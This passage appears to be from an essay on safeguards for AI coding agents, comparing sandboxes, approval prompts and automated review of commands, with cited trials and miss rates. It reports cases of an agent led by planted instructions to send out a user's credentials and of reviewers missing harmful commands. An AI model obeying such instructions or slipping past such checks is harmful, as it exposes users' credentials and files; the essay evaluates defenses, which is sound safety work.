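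A sandbox can help when neither a person nor a model would notice anything wrong. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the employee's credentials. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. A model that checks whether the user asked for the action would find that the user had. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee, who had already fallen for the trick. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the agent from sending them.

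A sandbox can also give a reviewer better evidence. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, records its effects and then has a model decide whether to keep or undo them. They tested it on commands that looked harmless but ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's automated review, which they ran with an OpenAI model as the judge. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

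When Caper's model had to judge without seeing the effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. A person looking at `python3 setup.py` can't see the command's effects either. Caper can't undo anything that has already left the sandbox, and malicious code could wait until after the check to act. Caper also needs independent testing, because its inventors ran the comparison.

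### Who checks the automated check

Automated reviewers are easier to test than human ones, because a company can run thousands of recorded actions through them. In Anthropic's trial, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands and did no worse in longer sessions. But its verdicts vary from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, it missed 10, 13 and 16 of them, so one good result isn't enough.

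Who does the testing also matters. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions against three Claude models with automated review. None of the 720 attempts, which were 72 scenarios run ten times each, succeeded. If repeated runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and a true success rate of up to about 4% is consistent with the result. Later that month, wunderwuzzi reported a targeted attack that succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small sample. A fixed set of attacks can't show how well a defense holds up against an attack designed specifically for it.

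Independent researchers could do more of this testing. The developer would not choose who checks its work, just as the industrial plants in the Gujarat experiment did not choose their pollution auditors. An outside body could choose the tests of automated review, keep them secret from the developer and publish the results for each new version.

When automated review misses something, the terms of use still leave most of the loss with the user. The blame may change, however, because it is harder to blame a careless approver when nobody clicked "allow". This seems fairer to developers, but the vendor's model now makes the decision while the vendor bears little of the loss when the model is wrong. The vendor's main reasons to fix the model's mistakes are to protect its reputation and keep its customers.

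A safeguard that people never see can also become theater. Wang and colleagues point out that users can't judge how far to trust a check they can't see. Users who hear that it is safer than manual approval may let agents work unattended on live systems. If the check catches 83% of dangerous actions, such actions would have to become almost six times as common before users were worse off than with no check. If it catches only 19%, as Ji and colleagues found for vague requests, an increase of about 23% would be enough.

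An automated check that users don't see can also become compliance theater. Garner Health, a US healthcare company, made automated review the default for all 550 of its employees. That may well be sensible, but an auditor who accepted such a setting as proof of safety without asking what the review misses would be making the same mistake as one who accepted a log of approval clicks.

Anthropic doesn't present automated review as a replacement for careful human review. In March it wrote that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to automated review is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though the testers in its trial had performed poorly. That advice is consistent with the trial result, because examining one important change is a different task from clicking through dozens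 of prompts. If a company keeps production credentials out of the agent's reach, the agent can't make such a change until a person steps in, so the company doesn't have to rely on users to notice it coming.
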